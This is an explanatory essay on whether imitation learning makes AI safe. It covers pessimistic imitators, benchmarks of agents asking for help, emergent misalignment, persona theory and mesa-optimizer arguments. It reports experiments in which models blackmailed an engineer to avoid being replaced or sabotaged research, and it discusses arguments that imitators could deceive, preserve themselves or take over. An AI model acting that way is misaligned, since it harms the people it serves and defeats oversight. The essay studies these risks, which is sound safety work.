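The machine takes the lower number in each column. Those numbers add up to 0.75, so it passes the email to the clerk with the remaining probability of 0.25. If the clerk then asks for a photograph, A's weight becomes proportional to 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and B's to 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06. After rescaling, A has 0.4 and B has 0.6.

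If model A is correct, customers get a refund with probability 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.775, counting the emails that the clerk answers, compared with 0.70 if the clerk answered every email. A replacement becomes less likely and a photograph slightly more likely, but no response becomes more than 1.25 times as likely. If any plausible model gave refunds a probability of zero, the machine would never give a refund without asking the clerk.

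### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and colleagues assume that the clerk's true policy is somewhere in the collection, with prior weight w_d. They prove that

P(the true policy always stays in the plausible set) ≥ 1 − α / w_d.

If the true policy starts with a weight of one in a million and α is one in a billion, there is at least a 99.9% chance that the machine never discards it.

They also show that requests for help become rarer. Let θₜ be the probability of asking at step t, and |A| the number of available actions. Then

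E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| × (24 / w_d + 12) / α³,

where E means the expected value and the sum runs over all future steps. If θ stayed at 1% forever, its cubes would add up without limit, so the theorem rules this out. It does allow questions to go on forever at a falling rate. If θₜ were 1/√t, for instance, the cubes would have a finite sum while the expected number of questions kept growing.

As long as the true policy is in the plausible set, the machine on its own never gives an action more probability than the clerk would. Adding the emails that the clerk answers raises the total to at most (1 + θ) times the clerk's probability, which gives the 1.25 in the kettle example. These factors multiply over a whole run, so a sequence of events during which the θs add up to 3 is at most e³, or about 20, times as likely as with the clerk in charge.

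The last theorem uses this to limit the probability of disasters. Suppose that some bad event would happen within t steps with probability p if the clerk handled everything. When p is very small, the probability that it happens under the imitator, with the true policy still in the plausible set, is at most roughly

t² × s / (ln(1/p))³,

where s is the right-hand side of the bound on questions. The limit approaches zero as p does, though slowly, since doubling the number of zeros in p only divides it by eight. Unlike earlier results, it needs no assumption about how bad the worst outcome could be.

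The theorem assumes that the world is "fair", meaning that customers and the clerk react to a reply in the same way whoever wrote it. This condition fails if customers reword their pleas once they know a machine is reading them. The machine would still learn to act like the clerk, but events might unfold differently than if the clerk had written every reply.

### Twenty runs of a travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulated travel agency with three clients. An employee recommends restaurants by specifying four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the employee says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of the employee. A client quits if some other set of probabilities makes the recommendations more than 100 times as likely as the right set does. A client who insists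 on a Michelin star quits after a single recommendation of a restaurant without one.

In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. That is about 4% of the recommendations, since most steps didn't require one. The imitator was cautious even when it could estimate the answer fairly well. After 1,000 steps of one run, the plausible models gave one recommendation probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, and the imitator used the lowest, 0.11.

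The simulation went far better than the theorems guarantee. With equal prior weights and the value of α used here, 10⁻¹⁴, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The limit on disasters would then constrain a bad event only if its probability under the employee had more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point. The theorems establish that this kind of caution works eventually, but nobody could use these numbers to certify a real system. Cohen and colleagues think better proofs could tighten the bounds.

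### When the right model is missing or hard to find

The simulated employee was one of the 531,441 models, but a list of models is unlikely to include one that matches a real clerk exactly. Cohen and colleagues name the assumption of an exact match as a main weakness of their results, along with the need to choose α without knowing w_d.

The assumption matters because agreement among the models is reassuring only if at least one of them is right. The clerk, for example, habitually ticks a "refund issued" box before writing a refund email. One model might predict refunds from the box and another from the customer's complaint, and both would fit the archive. When a complaint arrives and the box is empty, their predictions differ, so the machine asks for help. But if every model relied on the box, they would all predict no refund, and the machine would refuse one without asking.

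Even when the right model is present, finding it may take too many questions. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted models, and each wrong one mispredicts the clerk on just one email, a different one for each model. The machine then has to ask 999 times, because each email produces conflicting predictions and each answer eliminates only one model. If half the remaining models were wrong about each email, ten questions would be enough.

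Christiano raised a case like the slow one in the discussion of Cohen's 2021 forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. In that case the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w_d, and Christiano thought the true model of a person might have a prior weight below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴. Cohen conceded that the proven bound grows even faster, with about the fourth power of 1/w_d, but expected most wrong models to fail quickly on ordinary observations. Christiano was less confident, because a model with hidden goals of its own could predict the clerk perfectly until a moment it chose. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule under which the imitator asks fewer questions, because it ignores disagreements too small for dangerous models to have decided the outcome. The rule requires a limit on the total weight of such models, and nobody knows how to set one.

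The exact algorithm also requires far too much computation to run on a rich collection of models. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proposed using the algorithm as an anchor for a reward-trained agent, but acknowledged that it is intractable and that they lacked the tools to test the proposal.

Plaut and colleagues' method doesn't need a list of models. Their agent asks a mentor for help when its situation is unlike those it has seen, assuming that what is right in one situation is nearly right in similar ones. They proved that both the number of questions and the reward lost relative to the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps T, even when some errors are irreversible. But the loss can grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, the loss over a million steps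 is about 32,000 when n = 1 and about 530,000 when n = 10, and a customer's email has far more than ten dimensions.

### When nobody can answer in time

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power outage cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company's driverless taxis coped. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, but that the company couldn't help so many of them at once.

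A fleet of pessimistic imitators would have the same problem as these taxis, which are not pessimistic imitators. Copies of one system are unsure about the same things, so an unusual event makes them all ask for help at once. A low average rate of questions is therefore a poor guide to how many people need to be on call. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively. This reduces questions safely only if the extra confidence is justified.

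The theorems also treat the world as if nothing changes while the imitator waits for an answer. An AI driving a skidding car has to do something in the meantime. Even stopping to wait is an action, and in the middle of an intersection it may be one that no human driver would take. Kosoy's sketch likewise assumed that asking can never make safe behavior unsafe, which she noted is open to question. Software agents often need help before they take an irreversible step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a good warning signal therefore has to be early as well as accurate, because handing over a task is most useful before the agent has committed to an action.

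### Using disagreement among a few networks

In practice, designers can replace the full collection of models with an ensemble, a handful of networks trained separately on the same demonstrations. If the networks recommend different actions, the system asks for help. Cohen and colleagues cite EnsembleDAgger, a 2019 method that hands control to the demonstrator when the networks' recommendations differ enough. It made imitators more robust in its creators' experiments.

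Disagreement alone can miss danger, since a familiar situation can still be risky. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a method called ThriftyDAgger also asks for help when it estimates that the robot is unlikely to complete its task. ThriftyDAgger works only as well as its estimates of novelty and risk. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) found that uncertainty estimates didn't match the moments when a human would step in during simulated driving. A fixed threshold for asking also fails to adjust as the imitator improves, so the paper proposes using human interventions to teach the imitator when to ask.

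An ensemble has none of the pessimistic imitator's guarantees. Networks that share a design and an archive may all learn to rely on the "refund issued" box, and then they will all give the same wrong reply.

### Do language models know when to ask?

Imitation alone is a poor way to teach a machine when to ask for help. The person being imitated never had to wonder what they themselves would do, so the records of their behavior contain no examples of asking for that reason. A language model trained on human text can learn where people ask questions, but the model may be unsure in different places.

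For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed several essential pieces of information from each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agents could ask a simulated colleague for the missing information, but the colleague answered only relevant questions. In the database results below, a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Missing items it asked about |
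|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |

Newer models still have the problem. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave agents planning tasks in which a simulated operator knew facts missing from the records, such as that one van had to be back by ten. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to ask for these facts, its first plan was unworkable in 58% of tasks, though it planned almost perfectly when it had them from the start. One of the four models tested asked almost no questions. The other three learned 39–52% of the facts that affected the best plan and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that made no difference. Asking more questions didn't solve this. On a set of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and still learned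 only 37% of the facts that mattered.

Some agents also notice a problem only after they have acted. In *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one agent canceled a customer's flight and then found that there was no suitable replacement. The study tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask about the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Skill at ordinary tasks had little to do with skill at holding back, so more capable models won't necessarily hold back more reliably.

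These tests mostly concern missing facts about the world, whereas the pessimistic imitator is unsure about a person's policy. They are still relevant because an agent has to notice either kind of gap before it can ask for help. Deployed agents show some sign of noticing such gaps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, stops for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic adds that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

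In another approach, a model continually estimates its chance of success and hands the task to a stronger model when that chance is too low. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proves that the benefit depends on how accurate these estimates are, but leaves open whether current language models' estimates are accurate enough. A stronger model could be available when no person is, but copying its answers would make the machine more like that model rather than the clerk.

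Training can improve the judgment itself. Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a smaller model for asking about missing information without asking irrelevant questions. The model became better at asking and solved more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on. They could compute this reward because they had removed the information themselves, so they knew which questions were worth asking. A shop couldn't do the same for emails its clerk hasn't received yet, because it doesn't know what information they will leave out.

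## Are people good enough to copy?

The methods so far try to keep a machine close to the person it copies, which helps only if that person behaves well. The owner of the shop may have known the clerk for years, but has never seen how the clerk behaves with access to every customer's account and the speed to write to all of them at once. Language models raise a further problem because they learn from a large share of everything people have written, including the writing of dishonest people.

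### Would a copy of a person take over the world?

Cohen and Hutter expect training to steer an imitator away from seizing control of humanity, which no person has ever done, and from letting everyone die, which very few people would do. But training only weakly discourages a takeover that the imitator is unlikely to attempt. Suppose people never do a certain thing in the course of a task, and an imitator does it with probability q. That leaves a probability of only 1 − q for everything people do, so the imitator's penalty over the whole task, computed as in behavior cloning, is at least ln(1/(1 − q)) above the lowest possible. This minimum is infinite for an imitator that always tries to take over, 0.69 at q = 0.5, and only 0.01 at q = 0.01. An AI that regularly tried to seize power could hardly pass for a good imitator, but one that tried very rarely could, and a company might run that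 AI millions of times.

The argument also has a gap, because nobody has been able to take over the world, and some people might have done it if they could. Conquerors have generally stopped only when their armies could go no further. An imitator that ran in many copies, much faster than a person thinks, might have opportunities that no one in its training data had, so the data can't show what people would do with them. The claim about extinction is stronger, since most people would be horrified by the death of everyone they know. But the argument doesn't cover tyranny, which can do enormous harm without killing everyone.

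One reply is that most people don't want that much power. Someone who comes into $10 million will usually invest it and live comfortably rather than stake it on a small chance of $10 trillion. An AI that copied such a person well would be just as easily satisfied. But people disagree about how common this attitude is, and even a small ambitious minority would matter if the AI sometimes copied them.

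Another reply is that people gain power gradually, so an AI that seized it suddenly would already have stopped imitating them. There would probably also be many imitators, each constrained by the others and by human institutions, so none would have absolute power. Having many imitators is reassuring if they act independently, but a million copies of one clerk would share the same weaknesses, so an offer that tempts one may tempt them all.

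Imitation may also never produce an AI powerful enough to take over. In that case the AI would be safe mainly because it is weak, rather than because it is decent, and that safety would disappear if designers made it more capable in some other way.

### Decent people in bad conditions

People don't need absolute power to behave worse than usual. In an experiment reported in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 seminary students to another building to give a talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students who believed they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late.

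An AI clerk might answer thousands of emails an hour with no colleague to consult. A person would find that pressure intolerable, so it would be a mistake to train the AI on examples of how people behave under it. Because the AI doesn't get tired, its designers can instead train it on replies that a human clerk wrote on quiet mornings and have it write the same way during the Christmas rush. They can't do this for situations in which no one has ever been calm, or for situations no one has ever faced.

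Some unwelcome traits are nearly universal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) object that people try to preserve themselves and sometimes deceive others, and that an AI trained to imitate people can pick up both habits. Michael Cohen, one of the coauthors, also defends imitation. The two positions are compatible, since an AI could lie to keep itself running without coming anywhere near causing human extinction. Bengio and colleagues prefer a "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts the world without acting in it as a person would.

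Self-preservation is a problem for imitation because it isn't a vice in people. If a decent woman learned that someone planned to kill her that afternoon, she might well threaten to expose his secrets, and few would blame her. An AI that made the same kind of threat when a company planned to replace it might be copying her faithfully. The developers have to decide which human situation corresponds to the AI's, and being switched off may have no good human equivalent.

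### Whose conduct does a language model copy?

A base model has no single demonstrator. One way to picture it is as a mixture of characters, where each character c has its own policy π_c:

π(a | s) = Σ P(c | s) × π_c(a | s).

Here P(c | s) is the probability that character c is writing, given the text so far. Careful authors get most of the probability if the text opens like a medical textbook, but not if it opens like a forum for miracle cures. In that case, an accurate imitator will recommend the miracle cure.

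*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether language models repeat common human misconceptions. Lin and her colleagues wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, that many people answer wrongly because of a misconception. They used the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because people often write it. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family, as one would expect if they had become better at imitating the misconceptions.

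These results are now mostly of historical interest. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on the test than GPT-3.5, but improved greatly after training on human feedback. The questions have also been public for years, so a high score today might come partly from memorization. Developers got rid of most such errors by adding other training to imitation, and training by imitation alone would still encourage a model to repeat popular myths.

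### Acting out a story about AI

Some of the villains in the training text are machines. In 2022 Gwern Branwen published a short story, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, which Cohen and Hutter restate as an argument. In the argument, a model trained on human text comes to treat its recent actions as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI. It then acts as it predicts the AI in the story would act, so it takes control of humanity and causes human extinction. Branwen thought this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

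Cohen and Hutter reply that the training text comes from people on Earth, and that a model has no reason to favor the hypothesis that it is inside such a story unless someone sets one up. People have done that deliberately, as with the program ChaosGPT. Even then, the model would be imitating a human author, who doesn't know how to take over the world. The author can write that a machine seized every power station, but sending those words over the internet wouldn't give anyone control of one.

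This is a good answer about world domination, as long as the imitator plans no better than the authors do. But it doesn't apply to crimes that authors understand well, such as blackmail, where any competent novelist can write a letter that would work.

Some evidence suggests that models borrow from stories about AI. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which someone started the private reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips. An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any of Claude's later training encouraged that goal, so it probably came from the model's earlier training text.

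### The blackmail tests

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported that AI models from several companies resorted to blackmail in fictional office scenarios. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's earlier description of the set-up in a blog post of the same name. A model with access to a company's emails reads that it will soon be shut down and replaced. Other emails imply that the engineer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Anthropic tested 16 models, and VentureBeat reported blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for leading ones.

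The researchers had deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals. The models preferred an ethical way when one was available, and at the time Anthropic knew of no case of such misconduct in real use. So the rates don't show how often a model would blackmail someone at an ordinary company. All of these models had also received a good deal of training beyond imitation, so it is unclear whether imitation was to blame.

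In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's own models resorted to blackmail. The behavior might have come from flaws in the training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless, from habits Claude picked up while training on other tasks, or from a failure of later training to cover such situations, so that the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI. They concluded that the third explanation was largely right. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of conversations with a user, but in the blackmail tests the model had to act on its own with software tools.

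Their evidence includes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so the safety training may have been partly tied to the name. In another experiment, the team trained a base model to imitate documents about good AI conduct, including fiction, and then a small set of general chat transcripts. With enough documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Both steps trained the model by imitation, so this experiment is closer to the question about imitators than the original tests were. It supports the view that what a model reads affects its conduct, though Anthropic has published no comparable study of the other companies' models.

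### Bad examples in one field, bad conduct in others

A model trained on one kind of bad reply can learn to behave badly in other ways too. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and other models on thousands of requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The resulting models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and some of those answers expressed a wish to harm people. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that this wider effect did not occur when the code was secure, or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational.

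Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice, so removing the worst replies from an archive may not be enough to clean it.

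The effect also appears in smaller models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues trained four openly available models on harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked them eight open-ended questions. Depending on the model and the field, 17% to 35% of the answers were misaligned. After training on good advice in the same fields, the rate was never above 0.5%.

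The evidence doesn't show that a machine trained on a dishonest clerk's archive will become dishonest about everything, because language models wrote the bad examples in these experiments. Vetter and colleagues also trained models on human-written web pages about villains and domination, rearranged as answers to questions. At most 4.6% of the resulting answers were misaligned, and in that case about a third of all answers were incoherent. When a language model wrote new question-and-answer pairs inspired by the same pages, the rate rose to 10.4% and the answers mostly made sense. The team couldn't tell whether the question-and-answer form or the machine-written style made the difference. Training on real archives of bad human conduct might cause less misalignment than training on synthetic ones, or nobody may have tried the right kind of archive yet.

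### Which character would write this?

Marks and colleagues explain these results by treating a chatbot as a character. In their account, a language model learns from its reading to simulate many characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. In symbols,

P(c | examples) ∝ P(c) × ∏ π_c(yᵢ | xᵢ),

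where yᵢ is the answer to request xᵢ. The pessimistic imitator updates its models of the clerk with the same arithmetic.

Suppose a model has three candidate characters for a shop clerk and is then trained on replies that promise refunds the shop will never pay.

| | Conscientious | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of replies with a false promise | 1% | 20% | 90% |
| Weight at the start | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
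| Weight after one false promise | 68% | 26% | 6% |
| Weight after three in a row | 0.1% | 17% | 83% |

Three dishonest replies on one subject are enough to make the malicious clerk the most likely, and a malicious clerk would misbehave in other ways too. Honest replies counteract this. If two of ten replies in the training set are false promises, the malicious clerk has almost no weight, while the careless one has 59% and the conscientious one 41%. Real networks don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but the proportion of bad examples did matter in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Misalignment appeared when 75% of the programming answers were insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong.

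The account also explains why educational examples did no harm. Even a conscientious programmer will write insecure code for a user who wants to show it to a class, so writing it is no evidence of malice. Developers can use this by rewriting the requests in their training data as open requests for the bad behavior, a technique called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for bullying.

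Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into components called features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned versions made them behave better. Vetter and colleagues strengthened a single feature in one of their models, without any training on bad advice, and got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The feature was already present, which fits the idea that training selects a character the model has already learned.

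It is less clear how much of a model's behavior the account covers. Chatbots have made some very unhuman mistakes, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the limits of the network that produces the character, much as a novelist who is bad at arithmetic can't write a convincing accountant. That may be right, but it also lets defenders of the account dismiss much of the evidence against it. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure whether a model might have goals that belong to no character.

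If they are right, a small dishonesty in the archive could do a lot of harm. Suppose the clerk has instructions to tell customers that the system is down whenever the shop doesn't want to look up an old order. The machine could learn that the character it plays is willing to lie. It would be safer for the clerk to write, truthfully, that the shop doesn't look up orders more than a year old, even though this disappoints the customer just as much.

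### Choosing what the model reads

One remedy is to copy only good people. A shop can do this by leaving the curt clerk's emails out of the archive, but a general language model needs far more text than a carefully chosen group could write. Someone who types 40 words a minute, full time, produces about five million words a year. At that rate, a thousand people would need most of a century to write as much as even a small modern language model is trained on. Developers therefore start with everyone's text and narrow it down afterward.

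Developers can also change the mixture of text they train on. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained four base models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and about 550 billion tokens of text, and varied only what the text contained about AI. For two of the models, they added machine-written articles, stories and textbook chapters in which AI systems face a dangerous choice. These made up about 1% of the text. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

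| Text the model learned from | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AI systems behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AI systems behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random between two options would give 50%, so the models with 45% and 51% may have had no clear leaning. The evidence that bad stories make a model worse is therefore thin, and the increase did not carry over to the other scenarios. The fall to 6% and 9% is much harder to dismiss. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the better of two written options is very different from behaving well with real tools.

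Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. This may be because the added documents often show an AI considering the harmful option and explaining why it won't take it, while the filtered text contained almost nothing about AI in such situations. The advantage persisted after ordinary training in helpfulness and safety. When the researchers then instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the examples lowered scores on general tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. It also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment when they were later trained on bad examples.

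A little more imitation can help a model that has already become misaligned. Wang and colleagues started with a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned by learning to write insecure code. Training it on a few hundred correct answers was enough to suppress the malicious behavior. Correct health advice worked nearly as well as secure code, although the model remained more likely to write insecure code afterward. The researchers warn that other kinds of misbehavior may not be so easy to reverse.

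### Setting the scene, and giving reasons

A developer can also get better conduct from a base model without further training, by choosing the text that precedes its answer. Marks and colleagues mention an early method in which the prompt begins with fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant, so the most likely continuation of the fifteenth is another helpful answer. In terms of the mixture, the examples raise P(c | s) for helpful characters. But what comes later in the conversation also affects which characters are likely. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, emotional conversations could move models away from their usual assistant character.

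Training on good examples should make the character more stable, but Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on what the examples contain. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do something unethical, in situations much like those in their tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

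They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which a user described a difficult choice and the AI, facing no dilemma itself, gave thoughtful advice. The quality of the advice was essential, because when the team left out the final step, in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%. Training on advice about other people's dilemmas also seems to carry over better to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios resembling the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios.

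The shop's archive has the same weakness as the first set of examples. It records that the clerk refused a refund on an old toaster, but not whether the clerk was being honest, lazy or loyal to the shop. Many different characters would have sent the same email. If the clerk added a sentence of explanation to each difficult reply, fewer characters would fit the emails, and an imitator would learn to produce the explanations as well.

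It is harder to tell whether the explanations then govern what the machine does. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, models that answered open questions about Anthropic's principles well also tended to blackmail less, so they had learned to do more than recite a text. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did.

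## Could an imitator come to pursue goals of its own?

A customer writes to a shop on Tuesday morning that a teapot has to reach her sister by Friday. The clerk works backward from Friday before replying. The courier collects at noon and takes two days, so someone has to pack the parcel today for it to leave on Wednesday. The clerk then replies that Friday will be fine. An imitator that has never seen this deadline has to arrive at the same reply, and the most reliable way may be to do the same planning.

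Some alignment researchers worry that if training builds a planner inside the imitator, the planner might end up working toward something other than good imitation. Such a planner would be a subagent, a hypothetical process that pursues a goal inside a trained imitator. Neither the clerk being imitated nor the designers would have chosen that goal, so imitating a more decent clerk would not help.

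Cohen and Hutter's simple safety argument doesn't by itself rule out a subagent that imitates people well for a time and then stops. So they reply to Branwen's story about a model that acts out a role, and to five arguments in which the predictor contains a planner or a goal.

### Why prediction might require planning

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, even though it keeps water in the bottle, because it doesn't search for ways to do so. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer. They stress that the term refers to the whole network, not a subagent within it, whereas Cohen and Hutter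 mostly discuss such subagents.

Training can store a good response to each kind of situation, or it can build a planner that works out responses as they are needed. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two with a simple model. Let P be the optimization that training can do, measured by how many times it can halve the set of candidate policies. Let N be the number of situations that need different policies, x the amount of searching the network does for itself in each one, and f(x) what it costs training to build a network that can search that well. The total optimization behind each response is then

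(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 units, and a planner with x = 10 takes 500 of those units to build. With 10 situations, each response gets 100 units without the planner and only 60 with it. With 1,000 situations, each gets 1 unit without the planner and 10.5 with it. Human writing covers an enormous variety of situations, which is a reason to expect a general imitator of people to plan. This calculation probably overstates the planner's advantage, because it assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another.

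### Simulating a planner

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the most basic argument in a post on Twitter in January 2023. It has two premises, and Cohen and Hutter supply a third to connect them to danger:

1. A good imitator can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means.
2. So the ability to reason from ends to means exists somewhere inside the imitator.
3. That ability would find that gaining control over people is the best way to achieve its ends, and the imitator would do it.

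Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner needs to be given a goal, a list of possible actions and an account of what those actions do. To imitate the clerk, the network would run its planner on the clerk's goal and possible actions. This would produce a plan the clerk might follow, but wouldn't carry it out. They also point out that people plan slightly lazily and don't use every resource within reach, so predicting them doesn't require a planner that does.

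The dispute is about the third premise. When the shop connects the imitator to its email account, the plans do take effect, but they are still plans the clerk would have made. Hubinger and colleagues give the other side some support by suggesting that a system able to reason about other people's planning could probably reuse the same machinery to make its own plans, and that predicting human behavior might even require something like human motives. That makes a subagent easier to build, but it doesn't explain why training would produce one.

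### Which planner would training find?

David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) gives a possible explanation, which is that training might aim for a human planner and miss. The third premise below comes from Krueger's later clarification of the post:

1. A flexible model that learns to imitate human decisions, and that favors simple explanations, should come close to the process behind those decisions, which involves planning.
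2. It is unlikely to learn exactly the right process.
3. A planner without human limits is presumably simpler to describe than one with them, so the error may lie in that direction.
4. The imitator may therefore contain a planner that seeks power or resources as a means to its goals, which would be dangerous.

A person may think only a certain distance ahead, or be satisfied once a goal is well enough achieved. An imitator might learn the person's planning without learning these limits.

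Cohen and Hutter reply that the training data would expose the mistake. No one has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task, so a model that predicts such behavior would be inaccurate. They accept that in a few contexts every recorded action might happen to be optimal. But a model would then have to represent people as human planners in most contexts and as perfect planners in those few, which is more complicated than representing them as human planners throughout. And no one could assemble an archive of only optimal actions, because people can't reliably recognize them.

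Suppose a learner halves a hypothesis's starting weight for every extra bit needed to describe it, and the unlimited planner takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe than the human one. The unlimited planner then starts with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much weight. But that ratio halves each time the unlimited planner gives the clerk's actual reply half the probability that the human planner gives it. After 1,000 such emails the two have equal weight, and after 1,100 the human planner has 2¹⁰⁰ times as much. A language model trains on trillions of words, so no plausible advantage in simplicity would make up for regularly mispredicting people.

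The third premise is therefore the one that matters, and simplicity can decide only between planners that predict the archive about equally well. A powerful planner without limits would noticeably depart from what the clerk did, but a weak one might not, because it couldn't find anything better to do. The weak planner could become dangerous later if the shop gave it much more time to think about each email than it had in training. Cohen and Hutter's reply doesn't fully cover this case, though it isn't obvious that extra time would turn a weak planner into a powerful one.

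Krueger thought the reply was very good, but was unsure how decisive it was for neural networks, which don't weigh up complete hypotheses. A network might first learn to plan in general, and only later learn the limits and rules of thumb that people plan with. In between, it would plan without those limits. In ordinary behavior cloning, this period should be fairly harmless, because training only compares the network's predictions with recorded actions and doesn't carry out the predictions. It would matter more for a system that learns while it acts, or in situations so rare in the training data that the network never learns the limits.

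Krueger was tentative in the post, acknowledging that small errors might do little harm and that designers might restrict the network to models that can't plan. Krueger also noted that the clerk may know things that the archive leaves out. Without them, the process that best explains the clerk's replies may be quite different from the real one, and more data of the same kind wouldn't fix this.

### Making accurate prediction a goal

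A subagent might also come from the work of prediction itself. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky discussed a superintelligent AI that only answers questions, and objected that even this AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Cohen and Hutter extend the argument to imitators:

1. Imitating people means predicting what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to pay attention to and what to think about.
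3. Those decisions have to serve a goal, which is accurate prediction.
4. Most goals are best served by first taking control of humanity and its resources.
5. The part of the imitator that directs its attention would recognize this and act on it.

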